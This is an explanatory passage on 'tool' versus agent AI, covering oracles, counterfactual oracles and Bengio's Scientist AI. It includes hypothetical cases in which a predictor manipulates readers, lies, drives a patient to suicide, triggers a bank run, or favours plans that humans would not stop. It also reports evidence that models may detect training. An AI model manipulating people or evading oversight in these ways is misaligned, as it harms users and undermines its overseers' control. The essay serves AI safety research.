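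Tallinn also worried that, if the oracle prefers futures in which it has answered the question, it might take over more computers to calculate the answer to a very hard one. Karnofsky answered that a program must be able to predict an action's effects without performing the action, and that a formula applied to fixed data cannot take over anything. This is a good reply for a program written as a formula, but nobody had written one. Tallinn called the prediction function "a rug" under which the sketch swept all the potential problems.

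By the end of their exchange, Tallinn had summarised Karnofsky's position as three claims: that the first AI to match people at every intellectual task would be a reporting system, that its calculations would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance that all three were true below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky accepted the summary as close enough, and thought they disagreed more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science.

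Events have supported Tallinn's view of how people would behave. A language model that has only learned to predict human text resembles a reporting system. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a developer can make it pursue a goal by describing the goal in the prompt and letting the model write what a person with that goal would do next. A short program then carries out what the model writes. Connecting a predictor to the world in this way has proved easy and tempting, and developers now do it routinely.

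### Choosing what to display

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if nobody adds a master program. As the Deep Blue example showed, a program that explains its advice needs some standard for choosing what to display.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* shows how this can go wrong, with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It could answer that a $10,000 treatment works four times out of five. It could also answer that the patient will die soon whatever happens, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The program predicts that the second answer will make the patient despair and die by suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

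If the program ranks answers by their effect on the disease and then by cost, the second answer ranks higher on both, at 100% and $0 compared with 80% and $10,000. Requiring predictions to come true does not rule out the second answer, because the patient does die soon. Yudkowsky adds that a program that ranks answers by how good the final result is may say something false to bring that result about, and one that ranks them by the patient's happiness may persuade the patient to take drugs.

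In all of these cases, the program, like the one that printed "wait" for the distrustful caretaker, scores the effect of its words on the reader. Karnofsky's program would score treatments instead. It would not give the answer that drives the patient to despair, "you will die soon", because that is not a treatment, but it would still have to explain its plans.

In the essay *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the program to explain its plans. If a powerful program were asked to prevent human suffering, its plans would consist of steps such as funding a particular laboratory and emailing a particular politician. The plans would not be clearly labelled "kill everyone" or "cure every disease", so readers would rely on a summary to learn where the steps led. The criterion for a good summary would then play the role that a utility function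 plays in an agent. If summaries count as good when people later agree with them, the best plan by that criterion may be one that alters people's minds until they agree.

A more objective criterion might leave out something people care about, such as their freedom to run their own lives. Designers could not correct the criterion by comparing summaries of important plans, because they would not know what the plans would actually do. They could only practise on simple problems and make spot checks.

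Armstrong is right that choosing which consequences to mention requires some view of what matters. But writing a summary is easier than writing a full utility function, because a summary only has to mention the things people care about, not weigh them against one another. Readers can also ask about anything it leaves out. And if the summary is scored on how well it matches the program's own predictions, persuading readers doesn't raise the score.

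This defence works best if people can inspect those predictions. One commenter on Armstrong's essay suspected that Karnofsky had a transparent program in mind, and another replied that almost every method beyond the simplest was already hard to read. They were discussing spam filters, which are far simpler than current language models.

Armstrong also argued that a tool would favour plans that people would not want to stop. Suppose plan A reaches its goal with probability 0.95 if people finish it, but its early steps alarm them so much that they abandon it 60% of the time. Plan B reaches the goal with probability 0.7, and nobody notices its harmful side effects until the end. A tool that predicts accurately scores A at 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and B at 0.7, so it recommends B.

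Designers could prevent this by making the program assume that people will complete every step. Plan A would then come first, and readers could reject it as soon as they saw it. But the program would sometimes recommend plans that fail because nobody is willing to finish them.

### Why people build agents

Gwern accepts that a tool might be safer, but expects people to choose agents anyway. Drivers would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. The need for human approval also limits how much a faster program can help. If analysing a decision takes one minute and approving it takes another, even an instant analysis only halves the total time.

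Human approval can also add errors. In a form of chess played by teams of people and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also claims, more surprisingly, that agents will be better at prediction, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose engineers want to know the pressure at which a type of pipe bursts, to the nearest unit on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They can test a sample at 500, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. This takes about ten tests, whereas testing at random pressures would take on the order of a thousand.

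DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. A system that learns only from a fixed set of human games cannot explore positions that people never reach.

These examples show that a good predictor benefits from making choices, but not that it needs a goal in the outside world. AlphaGo played its practice games on a simulated board. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices within a calculation, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. For real experiments, Bengio and colleagues propose a program that suggests tests likely to distinguish between competing theories. People would carry out the tests after a separate check for danger.

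The economic argument is harder to answer. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report that narrow tools would win in the market despite the advantages of agents, but Bengio and colleagues expect competition to favour more autonomous systems. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. Each company or country can gain an advantage by giving its systems more freedom, even if everyone is worse off when all of them do. They think only global coordination can solve this problem, and that a safer way to get most of the benefits would make such coordination easier to agree on.

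### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system can influence events without being an agent. Google Maps, for example, changes the traffic it predicts when thousands of drivers follow its advice.

Suppose a program publishes the chance of a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors ignore it, and the chance of a run is 5%. If the forecast is 50% or more, it frightens them, and the chance rises to 99%. Two forecasts, 5% and 99%, are therefore exactly right, because publishing either one makes it the true chance.

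Suppose the program's developer measures its error as the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. The expected errors are:

| Forecast | If depositors read it | If nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.9311 |

If depositors read the forecasts, the alarming forecast has about a fifth of the error of the reassuring one, because an almost certain bank run is easier to predict than a possible one. A predictor that chose its announcements for their accuracy would therefore cause the run to make the world more predictable, even if it had no goal of gaining money or power.

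A predictor trained only to fit past data has no incentive to make its forecasts come true. Suppose its records cover similar banks for which nobody published a forecast, and 5% of them suffered runs. Training moves its answer towards 5%, because its answers cannot change the records. It can still do harm by accident. If the records imply a 60% chance of a run at a weaker bank, publishing that figure will frighten depositors and raise the chance to 99%. The forecast has then caused a run, but training did not select the predictor for that effect.

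The developer could unintentionally bring back the bad incentive. For example, the developer might release a cautious version of the program that announces 5% and an alarmist version that announces 99%, each for a different group of banks. If the developer then keeps whichever version turns out to be more accurate, it will probably be the alarmist one, even if neither program plans anything.

### The counterfactual oracle

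In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed removing this incentive with a design called a counterfactual oracle, which receives a score only when nobody reads its answer. For instance, a random device might seal one answer in a hundred until the event is over, and an automatic process would then score it against the result. People read the other ninety-nine answers, which receive no score.

The oracle must answer before the device decides, so it gives the same answer in both cases. Only the right-hand column of the table affects its expected score. In that column, announcing 99% has an expected error of 0.9311, so the oracle announces 5%. It gains nothing by frightening depositors, because it receives no score when they read the forecast.

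The answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. For the weaker bank, 60% is the right answer in a sealed file but becomes wrong when published. Users also cannot use this method to learn what would happen if they followed the oracle's advice. The method works only for questions that events will soon settle, and the file must stay sealed until then. It also controls only what the oracle gains from its score. If training has given the oracle another goal, it might still pursue that goal through the answers that people read.

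Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the program how likely an event is if the program's answer is deleted. A second copy of the program then judges whether showing the answer could cause harm. They also warn against questions whose assumptions contradict the data. A conditional probability divides one probability by another, and if the assumption is impossible, this gives zero divided by zero. Any answer would then fit, so the program might be free to pick one for its effects.

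### Scientist AI

This suggestion is part of Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an alternative to reward-seeking agents. In the original design, a world model generates theories that explain the available data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose one theory, with probability 0.7, implies a 90% chance that a drug works, and the only other theory implies a 10% chance. The inference machine should put the probability that the drug works at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

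In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, restricts its actions to giving probabilities, and aims to have no goals. Several features are meant to prevent it from acquiring any:

- Training uses fixed data and takes no account of events in the outside world.
- Each question has only one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.
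- The system starts afresh with every question, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.
- Longer theories start with lower probabilities, as in AIXI's prior, which counts against any theory that contains a hidden agenda.

These measures do not stop users from turning Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers, and feed back the results, as in Tallinn's master program. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, alongside laws and treaties.

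*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. It now centres on a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and an Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, much like the steps of a proof. Before training, another program rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. If an author wrote "never switch me off", the rewritten data record that the author wrote those words. The sentence becomes evidence about the author, and the Predictor is not trained to imitate it. The Predictor learns to judge whether statements are true, whereas a language model starts by learning which words come next, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out.

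The 2026 design also requires "consequence invariance", which means that training must never favour one version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause after release. The developer in the bank example therefore may not keep whichever version proves more accurate once depositors have read its forecasts. The developer may add the results to the data for a later model, but only as records of what happened.

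Ordinary code, called the scaffold, controls how the Predictor's answers are used. It first uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the chance of serious harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If two forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold selects one by a written rule, such as taking the safer one. As Armstrong's argument would suggest, somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, but that decision is now in code that people can inspect.

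The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

At any given level of performance on the training objective, some share of the possible Predictors may be dangerous. R is the largest such share across all levels, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

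Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured either. They expect a small R because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which few Predictors would do by chance. They also expect a small C, since consequence invariance removes any direct pressure towards such patterns. Training could still favour these patterns indirectly if they happened to occur alongside something else it rewards.

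The theorem covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor, not honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a neural network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and the Explainer would not reveal these. Nobody has yet built the program that separates facts from claims, and the paper only lists what it must do.

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. By late 2026 it had not reported a trained version. One experiment LawZero has published tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. All of the models could tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a technique used in training,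 so the result suggests that a model might be able to detect when it is being trained.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system, and that if Scientist AI were equally capable, there would be little reason to use the untrusted system. Bengio and colleagues had already said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. A company might still want the untrusted system because it can carry out tasks, while Scientist AI only estimates probabilities.

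*AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI the more modest role of one safeguard among several. For example, when an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates the likely consequences and a separate layer compares them with safety limits. Independent checks reduce the damage if the Predictor is wrong.

### Reporting systems in 2026

Companies now widely run leading models as agents, even for scientific research, where Bengio and colleagues had argued that agents may be unnecessary. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Google Cloud that does AI research autonomously. The agent beat the best published human results on 86 of 107 problems, with an average improvement of 25.2%. People working with a system that only reports might do as well, but developers have gone ahead with agents before finding out.

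Governments have begun to fund work on AI that only reports. According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the organisation in September 2026. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help LawZero open an office in Berlin and secure computing power in Canada.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. The guardrail will estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. The first Scientist AI would therefore work inside systems that act. It would only report probabilities, but those probabilities would determine what the agents were allowed to do.
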